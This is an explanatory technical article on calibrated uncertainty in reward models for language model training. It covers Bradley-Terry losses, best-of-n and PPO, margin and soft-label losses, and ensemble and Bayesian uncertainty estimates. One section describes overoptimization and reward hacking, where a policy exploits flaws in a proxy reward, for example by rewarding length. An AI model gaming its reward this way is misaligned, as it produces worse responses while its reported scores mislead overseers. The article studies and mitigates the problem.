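# Calibrated uncertainty about reward model reliability during training

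## Reward models, overoptimization and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how highly a human judge would rate the response. Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. They collect a limited set of human or AI judgments, fit the reward model to them, and use it to grade the language model's responses during training. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy.

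Every reward model scores some responses wrongly, and training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are right. Calibrated uncertainty methods are one way to address this. The pipeline estimates how far to trust each score, or the scores in each domain, checks those estimates against real outcomes, and gives doubtful scores less influence. Whether this can work depends on what the score measures and how training uses it.

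### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and response B claims that the sky reflects the ocean. An annotator picks A. The training example consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, with no score for either.

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, turns such choices into scores. It sets the probability that A beats B to

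P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of 0.69 that the annotator prefers A. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. Here the annotator picked A, so the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. It would have been 1.17 if the annotator had picked B. A training step on this pair raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap contribute little.

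Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions under which this formula describes human annotation. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. They also point out that reward-modelling data are sparse. On a chatbot leaderboard that uses the same formula, 130 language models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so its score depends almost entirely on what the network has learned from other texts.

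The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both makes them 6.2 and 5.4 but leaves the probability at 0.69 and the loss at 0.37. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so every reward function of the form r(x, y) + C(x) fits the same comparisons equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains why this matters when combining several reward models. Two models can agree exactly on the gap between A and B, yet their scores for each response can differ by five points. The minimum or median of such scores is meaningless, and their spread would suggest great uncertainty even though the models agree on the comparison. To prevent this, the paper adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which keeps the scores centered around zero.

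The free constant doesn't affect comparisons within one prompt, but it matters across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six open reward models to select the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for every prompt, the model's average score on separately generated responses to it. The subtraction doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it replaced 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses and lowered the selection's mean human helpfulness rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The average drop was larger for the three models trained on pairwise preferences than for the three trained on ratings. So the offset carries some information about quality in practice, although the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this.

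### What training does with the score

The simplest use of a reward changes no weights. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The usual measure of how far this moves the output from the original policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, in units called nats. The standard formula for best-of-n is

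KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this gives 0.64 nats, and for n = 12,500 it gives about 8.4. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at n = 12,500 because of limited compute. Its 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts already took some 700 hours of GPU time, and each further nat takes roughly 2.7 times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same text is very unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which should usually be the case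 for long free-text responses.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Under PPO (proximal policy optimization) the policy writes a response, receives a reward, and takes a small step towards responses that scored well. Practitioners usually subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π_init the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to write some response, and β is 0.1, the response loses 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30 points. The penalty takes no account of whether the reward model is reliable about that response. Eisenstein and colleagues make this complaint: one wants the policy to move far from its start wherever the reward is trustworthy, and a KL penalty charges for that movement too.

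GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each response relative to the others the policy sampled for the same prompt. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87. The advantage of each response is its distance from the mean in standard deviations, which gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels, which is useful, but the scale of the rewards also cancels, which is a drawback. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 produce the same four advantages. A reward model that barely separates the responses therefore moves the policy as much as one that separates them widely, and the update loses any uncertainty that a small gap reflected. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and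 Kapoor, 2026) used a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the reward enters the update on its own scale.

### Overoptimization and the gold-reward experiments

With enough optimization, any of these methods reaches a point where the reward keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw. Measuring it directly would take fresh human labels at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided that expense by using a model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the experimenters trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized the policy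 against a proxy and, unlike a real developer, could check the gold score at any time.

They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and fitted the gold reward R, measured from zero at the start, with two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. This β is separate from the penalty strength above, and each method has its own α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where all the gains from optimization have been lost. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. They expect the reinforcement learning form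 to fail near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold scores fell later in optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence, so it did no more than early stopping would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

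Gao and colleagues also consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both the reward and the noise normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores would then still raise the gold reward, but only by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) times the increase in proxy score. In the experiments the gold reward falls, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain the problem. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy can keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

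These curves date from 2022 and come from GPT-3 models on a single distribution of prompts. The gold model is also a language model and may share errors with its proxies, and the set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want. It also yielded no clean rule for how the amount of data affects gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, and the fits explained 95 to 99 percent of the variance. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises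 √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Their theory explains why. In a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, a policy at divergence K can gain at most about s√(2 min(K, log M)), where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward. This bound omits a term for how many responses suit a given prompt. Once K passes log M, the comparisons provide no more information, and further optimization risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. The experiments covered best-of-n and a mathematical idealization of reinforcement learning, with no actual policy training.

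### A gap of zero can mean two things

Uncertainty about a reward can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant data. Suppose the comparisons contain almost no Estonian legal letters, and the policy drafts a reply to an Estonian landlord. The reward model still returns a number, but a copy trained with another random seed might return a very different one. Enough labels on similar letters would resolve the difference. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement in the judgments themselves. Two accurate summaries of an article, one of three sentences and one of six, may divide annotators evenly, and more labels would only confirm the split. Such disagreement is common. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent.

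*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, sets out the standard way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Each model that remains plausible given the data assigns a probability p to "A beats B". The variance of the label is the variance of p across these models (epistemic) plus the average of p(1 − p) across them (aleatoric).

For the two summaries, every plausible model gives p = 0.5, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For two drafts of the Estonian letter, suppose half of the plausible models give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, which correspond to score gaps of +2.9 and −2.9. The average gap is zero and the average probability is again 0.5, but the epistemic part is 0.45² = 0.2025 and the aleatoric part is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The total is 0.25 in both cases. An average gap of zero can therefore mean either that the two responses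 are equally good or that the models disagree about which is better. The first is harmless, because the policy may write either summary, but the second is a reason to get more labels. Using a single network is no better, because after training on the sparse Estonian data it might well give a gap of 2.9, which would look like a confident prediction.

Papers do not always mean the same thing by an uncertain reward. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and attributes all aleatoric uncertainty to the annotator's choice, so uncertainty about the reward itself can only be epistemic. Other methods give each reward its own noise and estimate how large it is. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates aleatoric uncertainty in its tests by swapping winner and loser in some of the training pairs, and epistemic uncertainty by using samples from outside the training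 distribution. The two kinds are harder to separate in real cases, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether they separate cleanly in large models.

### Calibration, and where it holds

A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the pairs to which it assigns 80 percent, annotators should agree with it on 80 percent. To measure this, one sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual rate of agreement. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs, using the probability assigned to the higher-scoring response:

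| Pairs in bin | Average prediction | Annotators agreed | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 22 of 40 (0.55) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 of 30 (0.60) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.09, and all of it comes from overconfidence on the pairs with wide gaps.

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If an evaluation counts every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* recommends, a model that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor rely on measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, which also improves when a model tells cases apart. Calibration of this kind also applies only to gaps between scores. A single score can't be read as a probability, because adding a constant to every score changes it without changing any gap. When Agnihotri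 and Kapoor applied σ to one widely used reward model's raw scores and treated the results as probabilities of a correct answer, the average was 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47.

All of these measurements use held-out pairs, usually from the same source as the reward model's training data, but policy training moves the policy's responses away from that source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch in predictive quality between the held-out pairs and the policy's responses.

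Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same data, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 770-million-parameter models averaged 69.3 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when one model picked the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored that response significantly lower than the first model had. Given 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning lowered the agreement between models further, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

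Calibration can drift in the same way. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the judge they tested, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with known answers, so they could check the judge on the policy's own responses throughout training. They had calibrated the judge beforehand on 1,024 answers from other language models, where its ECE was 0.048. On 25,600 responses from the policy during training, the ECE was 0.074 and the rewards were slightly too low. In a second run, restricted to problems that the starting model mostly failed, the ECE was 0.11 and the rewards were too high, averaging 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. To detect such drift on open-ended responses, which have no answer key, someone has to judge the policy's current output afresh.

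## Margin losses and soft labels tested on preference data

The loss that trains the reward model can introduce miscalibration before policy training starts. The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won, so a slight preference for the scattering explanation of the blue sky over the ocean one produces the same training example as a strong preference. Many datasets record preference strength, and several teams have tried to use it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most developers still discard this information and that its use "has not converged as a standard practice".

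### Three ways to put confidence into the loss

Let Δr be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, and let m be a number that grows with the strength of the preference. Three losses use such information:

- margin loss: −log σ(Δr − m)
- scaled loss: −m log σ(Δr)
- soft-label loss: −q log σ(Δr) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δr)

In the soft-label loss, q is a target probability, such as the share of annotators who chose the preferred response. The margin loss reduces to the plain loss when m = 0, the scaled loss when m = 1, and the soft-label loss when q = 1.

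Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced the scaled loss at Nvidia and compared it with the other two forms that use a hard label. Their strength ratings run from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). For a pair rated 3, the losses depend on the model's current gap as follows:

| Gap Δr | Plain | Margin (m = 3) | Scaled (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0486 | 0.6931 | 0.1458 |
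| 1 | 0.3133 | 2.1269 | 0.9399 |
| −3 | 3.0486 | 6.0025 | 9.1458 |

With a gap of 3, the model ranks the pair correctly and confidently, so the plain loss is close to zero. The gap equals the margin, so the margin loss is log 2, or 0.6931, the same as the plain loss when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss of 2.1269 in the middle row because the model has ranked that pair correctly, and they suspect that so high a loss could drive it away from correct predictions. But training depends on the slope of a loss, not its value. The slope is σ(m − Δr) for the margin loss and m·σ(−Δr) for the scaled loss. At a gap of 1 these are 0.88 and 0.81, so the two losses widen the gap with nearly equal force. At a gap of 3 they are 0.50 and 0.14, so the margin loss keeps widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks confidently.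 At a gap of −3 they are 1.00 and 2.86, so the scaled loss corrects serious mistakes much more strongly.

Gradient descent on the soft-label loss moves the reward gap Δr in proportion to q − σ(Δr), so training narrows the gap once the predicted probability σ(Δr) exceeds q. For example, if q is 0.75 and the gap is 3, the predicted probability is 0.95, and the gap shrinks. The other two losses never narrow the gap.

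A loss described as having a "margin" may have m inside the logarithm or in front of it, because the Nvidia team also calls m a margin term in the scaled loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) prints a version that subtracts m after taking the logarithm, where it is a constant and would have no effect on training. The paper's description fits the ordinary margin loss, so a bracket is probably in the wrong place.

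### What a margin does to calibration

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and each annotator's choice enters training with the same margin m. If the model gives the pair a gap of d = r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

L(d) = −p log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − m).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best gap:

p · σ(m − d) = (1 − p) · σ(m + d).

Without a margin the solution is d = log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.75 that is 1.10, and σ(1.10) = 0.75, the true share. With m = 1 the solution is d ≈ 1.78, which corresponds to a stated probability of about 0.86. Other cases follow from the same equation:

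| True share preferring A | Stated with m = 0 | Stated with m = 1 | Stated with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With a margin, the loss preserves a soft label only when the label is an even split, because σ(d − m) and σ(−d − m) add up to less than 1 and so cannot be the probabilities of the two possible choices. For instance, each is 0.27 when d = 0 and m = 1.

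If every pair had the same margin, a developer could undo the distortion by converting gaps back into shares. But the margin varies with the annotator's rating, and nobody has rated the policy's new responses. A gap of 2.3 could mean 60 percent agreement if similar training pairs had a margin of 3, or 82 percent if they had a margin of 1. This calculation assumes that the network can reach the best gap for each pair. Since most pairs appear only once in the data, p is best understood as the share among similar pairs.

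The soft-label loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so a target of 0.75 gives a predicted probability of 0.75. Good calibration therefore depends on accurate targets. Label smoothing, a common shortcut, uses the same q for every pair. If 75% of annotators prefer A and q is 0.9 for whichever response each annotator chose, the average target for A is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the model becomes underconfident.

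The scaled loss also recovers 0.75 if both groups feel equally strongly. If A's supporters all rate their preference 3 and B's supporters all rate theirs 1, the weights are 2.25 and 0.25, and the stated probability rises to 0.90, which combines how many people prefer A with how strongly they prefer it.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open language models. Meta's annotators chose the better response and rated the difference on a four-point scale. The ablation compared a helpfulness reward model without a margin to two versions with one. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from the strongest rating to the weakest, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent, was:

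| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point at most, and the largest gains are on pairs that the model already ranked most accurately. The table has one figure per setting, with no repeated runs. Half a point could easily be chance, since Eisenstein and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.7 points between random seeds, though with smaller models and different data.

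The margin had a clearer effect on the scores themselves. As the calculation above predicts, they moved towards the two extremes, in what *Llama 2* calls a "binary split pattern", and the larger margin moved them further. The report warns that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift and recommends future work on reward calibration. It also describes its reward models as well calibrated, meaning that average scores rose with the quality ratings that human reviewers gave on a seven-point scale. Such scores can still overstate the probability that one response beats another.

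Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This wording points to the amount of data, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shortens it to "after scaling", which could suggest larger models. Two changes in the data may have contributed. As Meta's chat models improved during the Llama 2 collection, a growing share of comparisons fell into the weakest category, where the margin is zero. For Llama 3, Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses and, for some prompts, added a third response that an annotator had edited to be better than the chosen one. Both steps sharpen the contrast within pairs, which reduces the benefit of a margin.

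Wang and colleagues at Nvidia also filtered their preference data. They asked three to five annotators to compare each pair and averaged the three most similar ratings. They then dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those three ratings differed by more than two points, and the 22 percent where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. These steps removed most of the disagreement between annotators before any loss function was applied.

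They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 overall, but the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The scaled loss scored 92.7 overall. When the team started from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. Putting the high-disagreement pairs back into the training data lowered the scaled loss's score to 92.7, so filtering them out helped as much as switching from the plain loss to the scaled one. These differences are less certain than they look, because the team tried three learning rates and several checkpoints for each loss and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score.

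Strength ratings cost money, and many datasets lack them. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University instead used reward models to estimate the strength of each preference. They trained ten models on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher despite being trained on the original labels. To check the estimates, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54 percent of those with gaps near zero, and 16 percent of the 500 with the lowest.

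The team then used the average gap both as the margin and to identify suspect labels, which they either flipped or softened. With the plain loss or the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined, and accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated widely. Flipping or softening the suspect labels gave steadier accuracy on both sets of labels, with or without a margin. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating some labels as doubtful, which the margin alone did not do.

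Later methods compute the margin during training. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set it from the reward model's confidence, to avoid paying for human ratings. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed a version for chatbots that play fictional characters, where judging a reply takes expertise. A reward model built on a language model can still estimate how likely a text is, and their "act-adaptive margin" is

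M = log P(chosen response) − log P(rejected response).

The margin M is large when the model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. When the rejected response is more likely, M is negative and the pair has less influence. An additional loss term preserves the model's ability to write.

The team trained separate reward models for consistency with the character's background and for the character's appeal, each on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs. Agreement with human judgments rose from 56.5 to 68.6 percent for consistency and from 55.1 to 66.4 percent for appeal. Without the additional loss term, the figures were 65.0 and 61.5 percent, so the margin accounts for most of the gain. On a general dataset of about 80,000 pairs, the improvement was much smaller. Scores rose from 87.4 to 90.5 on RewardBench and from 66.8 to 68.1 on JudgeBench, a harder test. That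 fits Meta's experience that margins help less when data are plentiful, although the tasks also differ.

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin in the opposite direction, making it largest for pairs the model barely separates. It starts with a cost that averages two terms, the similarity in meaning between two responses and 1 − σ(Δr), where Δr is their score gap. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 and no score gap have a cost of 0.70. With a similarity of 0.2 and a gap of 3, the cost is 0.12. The method computes this cost between every chosen response and every rejected response in a training batch, then uses optimal transport, which matches two collections at the lowest total cost, to turn the costs into one margin per pair. A weakness is that many of these costs compare responses to different prompts, while the pairwise loss allows all the scores for a prompt to shift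 by an arbitrary constant.

A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way on 40,000 pairs reached 73.8 percent accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, against 68.8 for the plain loss, 69.6 for a fixed margin of 1 and 68.5 for label smoothing. The comparison figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues also corrupted 20 percent of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs. Average accuracy over three test sets was then 76.2 percent, against 72.4 for the plain loss, 74.0 for the fixed margin and 72.8 for label smoothing. Larger margins on pairs with a small or negative score gap did no harm at this noise level, even though mislabelled pairs have such gaps as well as difficult ones.

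*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating. If the chosen response is equally likely to be a 6 or an 8, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7, the chosen response has the higher rating in three of the four equally likely pairs, so the probability is 0.75. Unlike the margin loss, this loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share of preferences. An extended version also uses "good", "normal" and "bad" labels, where the data include them, to tie the ratings to absolute quality.

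On role-playing comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70.4 percent accuracy with the plain loss, 71.0 with a margin, 71.3 with ordinal ratings and 72.1 with the quality labels added. When the training data also included general comparisons, the margin (75.3) beat the ordinal ratings alone (74.4). The expected calibration error on RewardBench was 26.7 percent for the base language model, 10.6 percent with ordinal training and 5.2 percent with quality labels. But these errors are for the three quality levels that the extended loss trains on, and the comparison includes no Bradley-Terry model.

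### What happened when a policy used the rewards

Higher accuracy on held-out pairs does not show that a policy can optimize the reward further before quality falls. Testing this requires optimizing policies against reward models that differ only in their loss, and measuring quality independently during optimization.

Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models on rewards from margin-trained reward models, but published no matching run with reward models trained without a margin. It standardized the scores before PPO. This removes any overall inflation of the gaps between scores, but does not restore distinctions lost when scores bunch at the extremes. The main experiments on ordinal rewards did not include policy training.

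Wang and colleagues at Nvidia compared the losses using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses the log-ratio between the policy and its starting model as the reward. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a GPT-4 judge, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. The team considers the scaled version the best of the three, but each score has a 95 percent interval of nearly three points either way, and all three scored below the starting model's 55.7. Their reinforcement learning runs did better, scoring 58.6 and 85.0, but used only a reward model trained with the scaled loss, so those runs don't show how the other losses would have done.

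Fang and colleagues also used DPO, on responses that their reward models had ranked. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the plain reward model barely changed the score on a role-playing benchmark, from 3.25 before training to 3.26, while the reward model with the act-adaptive margin raised it to 3.58. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 3.51 and 3.73, respectively. This is good evidence that a more accurate reward model can produce a better policy, but not evidence about overoptimization, because the team measured each policy once, after a fixed amount of training.

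The Fudan experiment comes closer. Wang and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, so only the reward model restrained the policy. The policy's divergence from its starting model rose sharply and fluctuated late in training when the reward model used the plain loss or the margin alone. It rose steadily with the three reward models that flipped or softened suspect labels. GPT-4 preferred the responses from all four modified reward models to the plain baseline's, by more on harmful prompts than on helpful ones. A margin could therefore improve the final responses without making training more stable. However, stability is an indirect sign, because a policy can drift steadily towards responses that people dislike.

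Only Li and colleagues tracked a gold reward as optimization increased. They trained proxy reward models with 8 billion parameters on 40,000 pairs and used them for best-of-n selection, with n up to 405, on 300 prompts from outside the training distribution. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. Several of the comparison methods levelled off or declined beyond a divergence of 2 nats, or about 19 responses, while the gold score under *APLOT* kept rising up to 5 nats. That is a real difference in overoptimization, but over a short range compared with the 12,500 responses Coste and colleagues used to test their proxies. The gold model also comes from the same developer as the training pairs, so it may share their biases. A separate PPO run raised the average over nine benchmarks from 55.7 to 58.6, against 56.9 with an existing reward model. That run had no gold score,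 so it doesn't show whether quality would have peaked.

### Whether a margin measures trust

A margin based on ratings reflects how large a difference the annotator saw. This is related to the label's reliability, since Meta found that annotators agreed more often on pairs with clear differences. But such a margin can only strengthen a label's influence on training. Even at its minimum of zero, it gives the plain loss, which treats a doubtful label as certain. A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to treat both responses as equally likely to be preferred, and a scaled loss can at least give the pair a weight near zero.

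The adaptive margins are harder to interpret as measures of trust. When the reward model scores the chosen response only slightly above the rejected one, the Fudan method treats the small gap as a sign of a weak preference and sets a small margin, while *APLOT* treats it as a sign of a difficult pair and sets a large one. Both teams report better accuracy than with the plain loss. A small gap cannot be a reason both to doubt a label and to insist on it, so the gains probably come from changing how strongly each pair influences training, not from measuring how far to trust it.

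A margin also doesn't show how reliable the finished reward model is. It is used only while the reward model is being trained. Afterwards the model returns a single number for each response, with no sign of how much relevant data supports it. The ordinal model does return a spread of ratings with each new score, but that spread has been tested on benchmark responses, not on the output of a policy in training.

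## Ensembles and Bayesian reward models tested on held-out data

A reward model can give the same score to a response similar to its training data and to one unlike anything in it. Treating the two differently requires an uncertainty estimate for each response as well as a score. Most methods base this estimate on how much the score varies among models that fit the training comparisons about equally well.

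### Spread across several models

The simplest construction is to train K reward models separately, with different random seeds or different samples of the data. For a new response, the score r is the mean of the K rewards, and the uncertainty u is their standard deviation:

u = √[ Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) ].

Suppose five models assign rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to an answer about the blue sky, and rewards of −1.0, −0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 to a draft of the Estonian legal letter. Both means are 1.0, but the standard deviations are 0.16 and 1.70. This spread measures epistemic uncertainty, because more labels on similar letters would make the models agree more closely. An error that all five models share does not increase the spread.

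An ensemble of full reward models takes up a lot of storage. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each needed about 90 gigabytes. The models gave different scores to the same responses, although all ten were trained on the same dataset.

Using several heads on one frozen model takes much less compute. The language model reads the prompt and response once and produces an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. Small networks called MLP (multilayer perceptron) heads then each turn the embedding into a reward, and training changes only these heads. To stop them from becoming too similar, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting weights. The penalty cannot restore information the embedding lacks. If the frozen model represents Estonian letters almost exactly like English ones, each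 head will score the two alike, and the spread between heads will be small.

In a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) ensemble, each member has its own adapter and linear head, so the embeddings can differ between members as well as the heads. The adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

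Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries of a layer to zero during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout on after training, scores each response several times with different entries zeroed, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, whose reward is the log-ratio between the policy and its starting model.

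Practitioners also treat the spread of scores under dropout as epistemic uncertainty, but its quality is disputed. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite earlier work showing that dropout approximates the true posterior poorly. In a linear layer, for example, dropping an input whose weight is 2 changes the score by the same amount whether that weight was learned from a hundred comparisons or a million, so the spread need not shrink with more data.

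### Why the scores need a common zero

The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so models that agree on every comparison can still give the same response very different scores. The spread of an ensemble's scores therefore means little until the scores share a zero point. For a pair of responses, subtracting each model's average reward from its scores gives them a shared zero point.

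A pipeline often has to score a single response rather than a pair, so *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with the centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues introduced. The paper calls this a crucial step that others often overlook, although its own search for the best settings turned the penalty off for the MLP heads on three of the ten starting models. The penalty also acts only on training prompts, so the ensemble members' scores can still differ by a constant on unfamiliar ones. A safer measure is the spread of the predicted preference probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), because those constants cancel.

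### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head replaces the separate models with a formula. The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ the weights. Before using any data, the method assumes a prior in which each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.

For each training pair, let d be the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the Bradley-Terry probability of every observed choice. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives, up to a constant,

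J(θ) = −Σ log σ(θᵀd) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The most probable weights, θ_MAP, minimize J. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would find the same weights.

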